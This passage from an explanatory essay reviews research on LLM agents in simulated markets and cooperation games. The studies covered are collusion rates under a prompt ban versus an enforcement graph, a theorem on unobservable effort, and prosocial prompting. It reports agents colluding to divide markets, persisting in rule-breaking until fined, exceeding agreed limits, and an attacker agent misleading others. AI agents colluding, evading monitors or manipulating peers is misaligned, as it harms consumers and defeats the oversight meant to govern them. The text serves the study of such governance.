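Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations in each of three conditions, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44.4% with a written ban in the agents' prompts, and 5.6% with the graph. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Average collusion on their scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.1 to 1.8 with the graph. The comparison is better supported than Ng and Shen's because the runs were repeated and the graph reduced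 collusion in all six combinations.

The Controller penalised or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so a lot of firms kept breaking the rules until the penalties took effect. The collusion score uses the same two measures as the Oracle: how concentrated each product's market is and how far each firm specialises. A pair of firms that raised prices in some other way could escape both the score and the Oracle. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they did not test an attacker who tried to.

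A mediator could not have done this, because a firm that divides a market breaks no promise to its partner. Each quantity decision is legal by itself, and the harm appears only as a pattern over several rounds. Fixed code can penalise that pattern once it has formed. Prevention suits harms that occur in a single identifiable step, such as failing to deliver.

### The part that no contract can specify

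Even a well-designed mechanism can act only on what it can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it can't enforce high effort if nobody can measure effort. Two selfish agents will then contribute as little as the contract allows, although both would earn more if they both worked hard.

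Huang and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. A contract that cannot distinguish between two situations that call for different actions has to apply the same rule in both, so the rule will be wrong in at least one. The cooperation gap is the difference, averaged over all situations, between the best possible total payoff and the best total that selfish agents can reach as a stable outcome. The theorem shows that this gap is above zero for every mechanism that cannot distinguish between such situations.

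The proof depends heavily on the assumption that, whichever mechanism the designer picks, the best outcome is not stable for selfish agents in some situations that have a real chance of occurring. The gap follows almost immediately from this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when it can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. In the preprint, they claimed that no "realistic" mechanism could remove the loss, but in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* they make the more modest claim that no "common" one could.

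They propose to close the gap with prosocial agents, which also value the payoffs of others. Such an agent maximises

```
own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff
```

where λ (lambda) is 0 for a selfish agent. In Ng and Shen's market, an honest swap gives an agent 2 and the pair 4, for a value of 2 + 4λ. If the agent makes nothing and cheats, it gets 3 and the pair gets 2, for a value of 3 + 2λ. Honesty is worth more once λ exceeds one half, with no mediator or penalty.

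Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, where software enforced the contracts. On a scale where 100 is the best joint result, agents told to be selfish averaged 38.9, and prosocial agents, told to maximise the group's total, averaged 99.9. When contracts could cover every action, the gap shrank from about 60 points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant. This supports the theory, but the comparison is between two extremes. Agents given neither instruction scored 87.3 under the original contracts, so prosocial prompting added about 13 points. The prosocial agents were also told to maximise almost exactly what the experiment measured.

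A second experiment showed a more practical problem with contracts. Agents sharing a fishing pond often agreed on catch limits far below what it could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was wasteful. Like the lender's outdated policy, these contracts stayed in force after they had stopped serving their purpose. Enforcement also didn't change what selfish agents wanted, since they still tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds.

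Prosocial agents are a poor defence against attackers, who have no reason to adopt the same values. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group and cause it to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code or prompts before cooperating, but did not test this. Their prosocial agents differed from the selfish ones only in their prompts, which a model may not follow under pressure. Tewolde and colleagues chose to study mechanisms partly because the designer of an open market can't make every agent's owner install such a prompt.

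The mediator in Ng and Shen's market guaranteed delivery but had no influence over which agents chose to trade with each other, and version 6 did its damage through those choices. Ng and Shen suggest combining the mediator with prosocial agents. This might make honest agents more willing to produce and trade, but it would not necessarily stop them from believing an attacker's insinuations about an honest partner.
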